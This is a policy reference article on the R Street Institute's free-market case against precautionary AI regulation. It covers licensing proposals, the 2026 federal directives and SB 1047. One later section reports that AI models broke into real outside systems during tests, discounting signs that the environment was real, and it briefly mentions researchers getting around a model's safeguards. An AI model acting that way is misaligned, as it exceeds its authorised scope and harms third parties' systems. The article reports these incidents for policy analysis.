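# The R Street Institute and the free-market case against precautionary AI regulation

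## R Street, Adam Thierer and the argument for permissionless innovation

The R Street Institute is a center-right think tank in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for free markets and what it calls limited, effective government. It holds that developers should be free to build and release artificial intelligence (AI) systems without asking the government first, and that the law should address harms once they have been demonstrated. It therefore opposes licensing, which would make it unlawful to train, release or distribute an AI model without government approval. It has also fought state bills such as California's SB 1047 and supported federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. These positions rest on a general argument about new technology that Adam Thierer, the institute's best-known writer on AI, developed years before chatbots became a political issue.

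### The institute and its author

R Street grew out of a split in the Heartland Institute, a free-market group that publicly denied the scientific consensus on climate change. In May 2012 Heartland put up a digital billboard near Chicago that paired a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", with a caption about believing in global warming. The staff of Heartland's Washington center on finance, insurance and real estate learned of the campaign from an emailed press release. Heartland withdrew the advertisement within a day, but they still left and founded R Street, with Eli Lehrer as president. Insurance was an early specialty, and the institute's flagship publication was an annual report card on state insurance regulation.

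In 2024 R Street had revenue of $15.1 million, expenses of $14.5 million and a staff of 90. In 2020, during the pandemic, it took a federally backed loan of $1 million to $2 million, which its president defended by saying that R Street had never denied government a role in the economy. Its board has included people from the insurers State Farm and Renaissance Reinsurance. Ryan Calo, a law professor, has also served on the board. When Calo proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014, Thierer published an essay opposing it within days.

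Thierer came to R Street after a long career at similar Washington think tanks, and lists earlier posts at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute (as director of telecommunications studies), the Progress & Freedom Foundation (as president) and the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. The earliest R Street item in the same list of AI writings is dated 9 February 2023. R Street's *Artificial Intelligence* page names Thierer, a resident senior fellow, first among its leading scholars. Mark Dalton is senior policy director for technology and innovation. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Thierer (2024) also mentioned recently serving on an AI commission of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby.

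### Two defaults and the burden of proof

Thierer (2016) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that most disputes about technology policy come down to whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy something new. Permissionless innovation lets people try new technologies without prior approval unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The precautionary principle instead restricts a technology until its developers show that it is acceptably safe.

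Thierer defines the precautionary principle more strictly than that. In the book, it requires developers to prove that an invention will cause no harm to anyone, or even to "cultural norms" and traditions. Nobody could meet that test, and many defenders of precaution ask for less. The governments that adopted the Rio Declaration in 1992 agreed only that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Still, the strict version has supporters in AI law. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed a standard of "unlawfulness by default", which would require developers to justify an algorithmic system before using it.

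Neither side can prove much about a technology that is only a year or two old, so whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose. Thierer places that burden on those who want controls in advance, and asks them for a rigorous comparison of benefits and costs in each case. Thierer (2023) applies this to AI in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, borrowing from criminal law to argue that AI ventures should be treated as "innocent until proven guilty". In the book, Thierer calls permissionless innovation an "aspirational goal" and grants that some precaution may sometimes be necessary.

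One reason to put the burden there is that the harm done by forbidding a product is hard to see. Thierer takes the point from Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist who complained that people judge a policy by its visible first effects and miss the rest. It is easier to identify someone injured by a product than the benefits lost because nobody was allowed to build one. The book's main example is the ARPAnet, the government network that preceded the internet. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email over it for profit was both illegal and antisocial. Hardly anyone then could have said that the rule was holding back online shops and search engines. That became clear only in the early 1990s, after the government had opened the network to commerce.

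Thierer's other reason is about how people learn. He relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) against what he called "trial without error". If people must know how an experiment will turn out before they may begin it, they cannot begin. Meanwhile, existing hazards keep doing damage, including hazards that the forbidden experiment might have reduced. People learn things from failures that no forecast contains, and users adapt to a new tool in ways its designers did not expect. On this view, safety comes from experience, so a rule that prevents the experience may leave people less safe.

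The dispute over advanced AI depends on the exceptions to permissionless innovation. Thierer's book has a table that describes the harms that might justify precaution as highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and those that generally do not as improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. Government restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas are obvious examples of justified precaution.

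The table leaves unclear whether a harm must have all five features or only some. The uranium example suggests that some are enough, because any given private owner of uranium would probably not cause a disaster, and governments restrict it because the disaster would be so large. In a later study, Thierer joins the items in a similar list with "or", which also suggests that a harm need not have every feature. Anyone who thinks all five are required can dismiss a catastrophe from advanced AI as too speculative and distant. If only some are required, an irreversible catastrophe could qualify for precaution under Thierer's own test even at a modest probability.

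### What would stand in for prior approval

The case for permissionless innovation needs to explain what happens when a technology causes harm. Thierer (2023) offers an explanation in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Policy Study No. 283). He starts from the fact that the United States has no Federal Computer Commission or Bureau of Consumer Electronics, yet people harmed by computers and electronics have remedies. Thierer thinks the same remedies will cover most harms from AI.

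Agencies can provide some of these remedies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a firm uses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall dangerous products. Thierer cites a February 2023 recall in which NHTSA had Tesla correct its "Full Self-Driving" software in more than 300,000 cars through an over-the-air update. An injured person can also sue for negligence, defective design, failure to warn or breach of contract. Civil rights, credit and housing statutes already forbid discrimination, including when an employer or lender discriminates by algorithm. Insurers add pressure when they demand better practices from the firms they cover.

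Thierer would supplement these legal remedies with soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidance that shape conduct without being legally binding. Professional bodies write ethical codes, auditors check systems against them, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In his view, government's best role is to bring the parties together. He proposes a standing committee under NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration instead of a new regulator, but accepts that some advance rules "may eventually become more necessary".

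Driverless cars are the study's test case. In September 2016, NHTSA suggested requiring approval before the cars could be sold, as is done with aircraft. The agency acknowledged that this would require new legislation and far more resources. Certifying an aircraft typically took three to five years, and certifying the Boeing 787 took eight years and about 200,000 hours of government staff time. The Department of Transportation then dropped the idea without announcing it and issued a series of guidance documents, which replaced "shall" and "must" with things that manufacturers "should consider". Thierer argues that delaying safer cars for years would have led to more deaths, because human drivers kill so many people.

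The driverless car case is an incomplete model for AI because it covers only the federal level. California required a state permit before a company could run cars without drivers on public roads, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Prior permission and permissionless innovation therefore both applied to the same technology, and the state could halt the cars quickly because it had permits to suspend.

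The argument has a deeper problem with liability. Thierer credits much of the internet's growth to Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The early internet was therefore free from prior approval and also protected from many lawsuits. For AI, Thierer proposes that lawsuits deal with harms after they occur. Yet the same study contains a warning that American courts may burden developers too heavily, and in December 2023 Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann published an R Street article whose title predicted that generative AI innovation would be "decimated" without Section 230 protections. The case for relying on courts instead of advance screening is weaker if developers receive immunity. The argument then depends more on voluntary codes and on how vigorously agencies act.

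### How good is the evidence that precaution is costly?

Thierer's growth statistics don't show how much innovation a given rule prevents. The book cites a 2010 Commerce Department paper that links technological innovation to three-quarters of American growth since the Second World War, and two surveys that put the contribution of technological progress in Western countries at 30 to 34 percent. These estimates are far apart, and all of them measure the value of innovation rather than the effect of regulation. The ARPAnet story comes closer, but it is a single case that Thierer picked knowing how it ended, and the rule in question was a ban on commercial use, which is much blunter than a safety review. The 200,000 hours cited for the Boeing 787 measure only the burden of certification. A fair test would also count the crashes that certification prevented.

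European privacy law offers better evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the European Union in May 2018 and put new duties on anyone who handles personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that the law cut long-run consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third.

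This estimate supports Bastiat's point. It is hard to know in advance which new apps will succeed, so when half of the entrants disappear, some future successes disappear with them, and users can't know which ones they missed. However, the estimate covers only the losses, not whatever people gained in privacy.

The finding is also somewhat hard to apply to AI. The GDPR does not generally require developers to obtain approval before releasing an app, so the study measures the effect of compliance duties backed by fines. It does not show how much larger or smaller the effect of a prior-approval system would be. The developers differ too. The Play Store is full of apps by tiny developers, who may quit over a modest legal bill. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come from a handful of companies that spend enormous sums on them and would hardly notice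 the same bill. The finding therefore applies most directly to broad rules that cover every small firm building a product with AI, and much less to a rule confined to a few of the largest developers.

### When harm cannot be undone

All of this assumes that someone survives the error and can learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2002 about risks to the survival of humanity, rejected that assumption for the worst cases: "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." A workshop can repair a faulty car, and a court can order compensation for an unfair loan decision, but such remedies are useless after a catastrophe that kills the claimants or permanently disables the institutions that would have responded. If advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe, waiting for proof of harm before regulating it would mean waiting too long.

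Thierer (2023) concedes part of the objection in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He writes that autonomous weapons pose risks that are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that some precautionary regulation may be needed to avoid them. He gives pervasive facial recognition by the police as another possible exception. Elsewhere he has accepted that soft law will not be enough against genuine existential threats, which will still require binding law.

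Thierer rejects the step from there to a general rule of precaution. He notes that Bostrom himself thought halting technological development would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere. Thierer adds that people use "existential" far too loosely, sometimes of social media, and that false alarms make the public less alert to real dangers. Most of the study then examines whether control could work. He argues that no major power will hold back while it suspects its rivals of pressing ahead. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly developed such weapons on a massive scale. Software is harder to track than uranium. A worldwide system able to watch every laboratory would be an instrument of repression, and some proposals for enforcement, such as air strikes on data centers, could start a war. Controls would also slow the inventions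 that protect people from other dangers. Thierer instead recommends constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, with agreements among small groups of countries where broader agreements fail.

These are serious arguments against a global regulator and a worldwide pause in AI development. They are weaker against the more modest proposal that one country should test its own most powerful models before release, which requires neither a world government nor surveillance of every laboratory. Thierer's point about rivals still applies, since a country that delays its own developers may lose ground, but the size of that loss has to be weighed against the benefits of testing.

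The study's use of history is also less reassuring than it looks. Thierer recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life might end before the close of the century unless the world united under a single government. Neither the world government nor the catastrophe came about. But nuclear weapons were never left to permissionless innovation. States controlled the materials and signed treaties, and the world's stock fell from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to under 14,000. Thierer grants that nobody can say how much of this was due to the treaties and how much to the expense of building a bomb, and adds that material costs would not limit the spread of software in the same way. If expense was the main cause, the nuclear record is a poor reason to feel safe about AI.

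A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from neither Thierer nor Bostrom. Let p be the chance that a technology causes a given harm, L the size of the loss, r the share of the loss that people can repair afterwards, and e the share of the remainder that screening in advance would prevent. Screening then pays when

p × L × (1 − r) × e > the cost of delay.

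Suppose that the delay from screening costs $10 billion, that the chance of harm is 1 percent, and that screening prevents half of any irreparable loss. If the harm would cause a loss of $500 billion, nine-tenths of it repairable, the expected benefit of screening is 0.01 × $500 billion × 0.1 × 0.5, or $0.25 billion. That is a fortieth of the cost of delay, so screening is not worthwhile, as Thierer would expect. If the loss would be $50 trillion and none of it could be repaired, the expected benefit is 0.01 × $50 trillion × 1 × 0.5, or $250 billion. Screening is then worthwhile, because its expected benefit is twenty-five times the cost of delay.

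The break-even probability depends heavily on whether the loss can be repaired and how large it is. Screening is worthwhile for the repairable loss only if the chance of harm exceeds 40 percent, but for the irreparable one it is worthwhile above 0.04 percent, or one chance in 2,500. A demand that harm be "highly probable" therefore makes good sense for repairable losses but very little for irreparable ones.

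Thierer could accept the formula, which is a small benefit-cost analysis, and dispute nearly every number in it. He objects to policy built on worst cases because a critic who is free to imagine any loss can make L so large that even a tiny p justifies any restriction. If the chance of the $50 trillion loss is one in 100,000 and screening prevents only a tenth of it, because rivals ignore the rule or the software leaks, the benefit falls to $50 million. Thierer would also set the cost of delay higher to include medicines that arrive late, ground lost to China, and dangers created by the controls themselves. Those who share Bostrom's worry put r near zero for the worst outcomes and think that even imperfect screening would catch a good deal.

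No one has measured p or e for the most advanced AI systems with anything like the precision the formula implies. When the inputs are this uncertain, the outcome again depends on who bears the burden of proof, and each side assigns that burden according to which mistake it fears more. Thierer fears that a rule will prevent benefits nobody will ever see, while the critics fear the release of a system that nobody can take back.

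## The case against licensing AI models and creating an AI agency

Licensing AI models puts the burden of proof on the developer. The idea entered American politics on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, The Washington Times (2023) reported, and wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Later that month, Microsoft published a blueprint that proposed licensing highly capable models and the data centers that run them. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework that included a new AI agency, licensing requirements and increased liability for developers, according to the libertarian magazine Reason.

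### How a license would work

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, researchers who favor licensing, set out a fuller version in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which borrows from the agencies that approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors.

Lawmakers would first decide which models need a license. They could set the threshold by the computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance, or by the model's capabilities, which nobody knows for certain until the model exists. Altman preferred capabilities. A developer above the threshold would then submit a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, backed by tests and an analysis of how people might misuse it. Mark and Scher want developers to submit the safety case before development begins.

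The agency would check the evidence at up to three points: before training, before the developer offers the model to customers over the internet, and before it publishes the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Like nuclear regulators, the agency could also require physical precautions, such as keeping a system disconnected from outside networks. If the agency refused a license, the developer could not go ahead but could appeal to a court, where the government would have to justify the refusal.

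Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the idea in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Reason reported that under the bill, developers of advanced AI would send information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment.

Even sympathetic scholars doubt that drug approval transfers neatly to AI. Carpenter (2024) identifies several problems with the fit, including the difficulty of defining the regulated product. A drug has a fixed formula, whereas a model behaves differently after further training or when a user connects it to other software. The public might therefore use a model that behaves differently from the one an agency approved. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) proposes starting with cybersecurity as a partial answer. Testers can determine fairly objectively whether a model has found and exploited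 a software flaw, but it is much harder to determine whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

### Capture and delay

Thierer and Neil Chilson, now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, responded to the first proposals within weeks in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They argued that a regulator devoted to one industry is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to govern, because the agency and the established firms both dislike disruption and firms that help write the first rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs. They found it telling that senators at the May hearing had thanked Altman for asking to be regulated. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), Chilson and Thierer added that big companies can pay lawyers and survive a delayed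 launch, while startups, university labs and open-source developers cannot.

A high threshold for licensing answers much of this objection. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), only three American companies have a clear lead in frontier models. A startup that builds a product on one of their models would not need a license. But the threshold would have to keep rising, because a fixed one would cover smaller and smaller developers as older capabilities become cheaper to build. Companies that already hold licenses would have little reason to ask the agency to raise it.

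Chilson and Thierer base their argument about delay on the history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency approved propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it. It did not approve the drug for high blood pressure until 1978. Chilson and Thierer cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. They contrast the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to reach the market with the lifespan of AI models, which "come and go in just 10-15 months".

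That comparison overstates the delay, because the 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery and include laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months, but that is still most of a model's commercial life, so the objection still holds. A much shorter review would also be difficult. When the White House considered a 90-day window in 2026, Chilson pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, and Lawfare called it an open question whether the government's testing center had the staff to keep up. Mark and Scher concede that administrative procedure may prove too slow for AI.

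### Open models and free speech

Open models, whose developers publish the weights, are the hardest for a licensing agency to control. It can refuse permission before release, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. An American company that publishes a model is at least easy to identify, and Mark and Scher would require it to get approval first. A foreign company would be harder to license. In May 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, Tech Policy Press reported. He argued for hardening American systems instead of constraining American companies.

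The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* classifies licensing and export controls as "nonproliferation", an attempt to limit how many people can obtain a powerful model. They expect such limits to fail as the knowledge needed to build these models spreads, and to leave society dependent on a few suppliers and badly prepared for that failure. They favor resilience instead, which means strengthening defenses that work no matter who has the model.

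But defenders need time to build those defenses, and one way to provide it is to give them a model before everyone else. Chilson and Thierer call early access for cybersecurity defenders "reasonable". This means the general public gets the model later, so Chilson and Thierer accept some delay as long as no official can compel it. The difficulty of recalling open models is an argument against licensing, but it is also a reason to check them before release, provided that the check would keep the capability out of circulation. If a Chinese developer will publish an equivalent in six months, the check would do that for only six months.

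Chilson and Thierer object on free-speech grounds that an approval process for tools that generate speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on expression before it takes place. American courts are deeply suspicious of such bans. To stop a newspaper from publishing, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, a standard it failed to meet in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971.

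Mark and Scher think licensing would face an easier test. Courts treat a permit system as an administrative prior restraint, and allow it if it has clear standards, decides promptly, gives access to judicial review and makes the government justify each denial. Mark and Scher also doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights at all. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged a rule that required a government license to export an encryption program. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but its reasoning covered source code, which people write and read, not the machine-readable object code that weights resemble.

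The Bernstein case is less favorable to licensing than this suggests. The panel struck the rule down because it gave officials too much discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

If judges decided that safety tests target the content of a model's answers, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept preventing biological weapons as a compelling interest more readily than preventing a loss of control over AI. They point to a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. So the objection would probably defeat a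 vague licensing rule that let officials refuse licenses as they pleased, but it might not defeat a precise one.

### Do existing agencies have the powers?

Thierer and Chilson also argued in 2023 that the United States already had plenty of regulators. They counted 2.1 million federal civilian workers and 50 independent commissions, and said the agencies that oversee medicine and transport have the knowledge needed to judge AI in those fields. An agency with authority over every use of AI, they argued, would need to duplicate all this expertise and would become "a shadow legislator".

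This argument is persuasive against a general Department of AI but less so against a license for frontier models alone, because a model's ability to break into computers exists before any hospital or carmaker buys it. No existing agency has clear authority over that ability. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would require a new statute, though in June 2026 the government tried to manage without one.

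### From the "FDA for AI" to the June directive

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which future models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). President Trump pulled a draft order later in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China.

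Trump signed the final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security's commentator regretted that clause because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind.

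Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a special license to distribute two of its models abroad or share them with anyone who was not a U.S. citizen. Anthropic had released the two, which were versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for selected cybersecurity defenders and had fewer. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

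The legal basis was probably export control law. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Commerce can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without public rulemaking, and had done so to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but doubted that it covered people who only use a model over the internet, because the House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. Commerce published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented.

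The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Sacks said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did both. If Anthropic is right, the directive kept very little from attackers.

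On June 26 the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments and did not say whether officials had demanded them.

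On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the administration had created a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, came to the same conclusion in August, after officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

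The Center sees a stark contradiction between the directive and section 3(c). The two do conflict politically, but section 3(c) governs only how to read section 3 of the order, so it did not stop Commerce from using a different law. A promise not to license AI models therefore means little as long as an older statute lets officials do much the same thing by sending a letter.

The episode also changes the argument about regulatory capture. Sacks had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", but Anthropic was the company that lost its product. The Cato Institute, a libertarian ally of R Street on this question, warns that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that are out of political favor. That warning fits the events of June 2026 better than the older worry that firms would capture their regulator, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon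 in court.

### What Chilson and Thierer asked of Congress

Chilson and Thierer (2026) responded on June 14 in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* They condemned the directive despite having little sympathy for Anthropic, which they said had done more than any other firm to whip up panic about frontier models. They compared the directive to the FDA suddenly ordering everyone to stop drinking milk without giving a reason. Because all software has flaws that need patching, they argued, a government that can withdraw a model over an unexplained flaw can withdraw any model, and companies will hold back new ones. They also feared that the precedent would help Anthropic, which could now offer formal licensing as a tidy replacement for arbitrary orders.

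Their remedy was a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and transparent procedures. They wrote that civilian authorities should direct it and that the "military-industrial complex" must not take it over.

This qualifies the earlier position. In 2023 Thierer and Chilson wanted policymakers to examine each application of AI separately and to fill any gaps through existing agencies. As late as June 8, 2026, in an article against government ownership, Thierer recommended "generally applicable regulations". A framework for frontier model safety, by contrast, regulates the models themselves, whatever people use them for. The position seems to have changed because the absence of a statute no longer protected developers from prior approval.

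They still did not support licensing. The same essay treats Anthropic's preferred system as something to resist, and in May they had proposed limiting the government's role to supporting voluntary testing, standards, information-sharing and "rapid response to concrete threats". They did not say whether their framework would make any test compulsory or let anyone stop a release.

Others have answered that last question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued a few days before the directive that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Both share Chilson and Thierer's objection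 to orders issued in secret or without standards. They still disagree with the pair over whether the government should have the power to block or restrict a model, and it is hard to imagine a rapid response to a concrete threat without some such power.

### Has the harm now been shown?

The evidence of harm that Thierer asks for is stronger than it was in 2023. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta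 and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

This harm is no longer speculative, but it is far from an irreversible catastrophe. Thierer could fairly reply that the companies found the failures, disclosed them and learned from them, much as trial and error is supposed to work. The remedies he relies on fit less well, because the June order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and in these cases nobody at the developer meant to break into anything.

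The incidents also give only weak support to licensing. They happened during testing, so an agency that examined models only before release would have acted too late, and by requiring more tests it might have created more chances for the same mistake. The incidents better support rules on how developers contain a model during testing, like the safety features that nuclear regulators require in a reactor. Such rules need not decide who may release a model, so someone who opposes release licenses, as Thierer does, could still accept them.

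### Public ownership and the Sanders–Casar bill

Some proposals go well beyond licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a cut of profits. Thierer rejected both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition between firms shows which products work, and that a government that owns part of the industry will end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. The events of June strengthen this objection, because a government that held shares in one developer and controlled its rivals' releases would have an obvious conflict of interest.

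In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a model review process in place. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

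In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the bill's provisions some of the most radical ever proposed in American legislation and say it would damage competition, national security and free speech. They also argue that Sanders's program contradicts itself, because a pause would shrink the profits that public ownership is supposed to distribute. To show what is at stake, they cite a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

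The charge of contradiction is weak. A senator can consistently want the public to share in the profits of AI and want less AI, just as governments tax tobacco and discourage smoking. The investment figure shows that a pause would be expensive, but supporters of a pause are unlikely to deny this, since they think the alternative could be machines that humans cannot control.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is more open to criticism. It covers a system that could overthrow the government, but also one that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the second description. The permanent ban would then apply to products that millions of people use, and no review by the new department could make them legal.

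## The case against state AI bills, from California's SB 1047 to Colorado

Congress has not passed a licensing law, but states have written their own AI legislation. R Street opposed both the legislation that governs how companies develop the largest models, such as California's SB 1047, and the legislation that governs how businesses use AI in decisions about people, such as Colorado's 2024 law, which covers hiring and insurance.

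### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in late August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that trained such a model further would have had the same duties if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

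The bill addressed "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

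Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and from 2026 it would also have needed an independent audit every year.

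The attorney general could sue for damages and ask a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million.

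Early versions also created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office funded by developers' fees. Wiener dropped it in August, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors. Its main tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. The agency would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors, but it would not approve models. SB 1047 therefore did not require licenses, although its ban on unreasonably risky releases applied before any harm occurred.

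### R Street's objections and the replies

R Street signed two coalition letters against the bill. The first, R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* from June 2024, objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models, and that they could face criminal charges over things they did not control. The August amendments dealt with much of this by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and removing the penalty of perjury, so that the bill created no new crime.

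The coalition argued in its second letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), dated August 27, that the bill still regulated the development of models when it should punish the people who misuse them. Earlier that month, Wiener (2024) had answered similar criticism from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the bill required the largest developers to run safety tests they had already promised, and that the public should not depend on unenforceable promises.

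Wiener has the stronger argument where the harm is very large. A court can punish someone who uses a model to attack a power grid, but the attacker is unlikely to have $500 million to pay for the damage. Thierer's own list of remedies for AI harms includes suits for negligence and defective design, which also hold a maker responsible for how it built a product. SB 1047 would also have let a state official enforce that duty before anyone was hurt.

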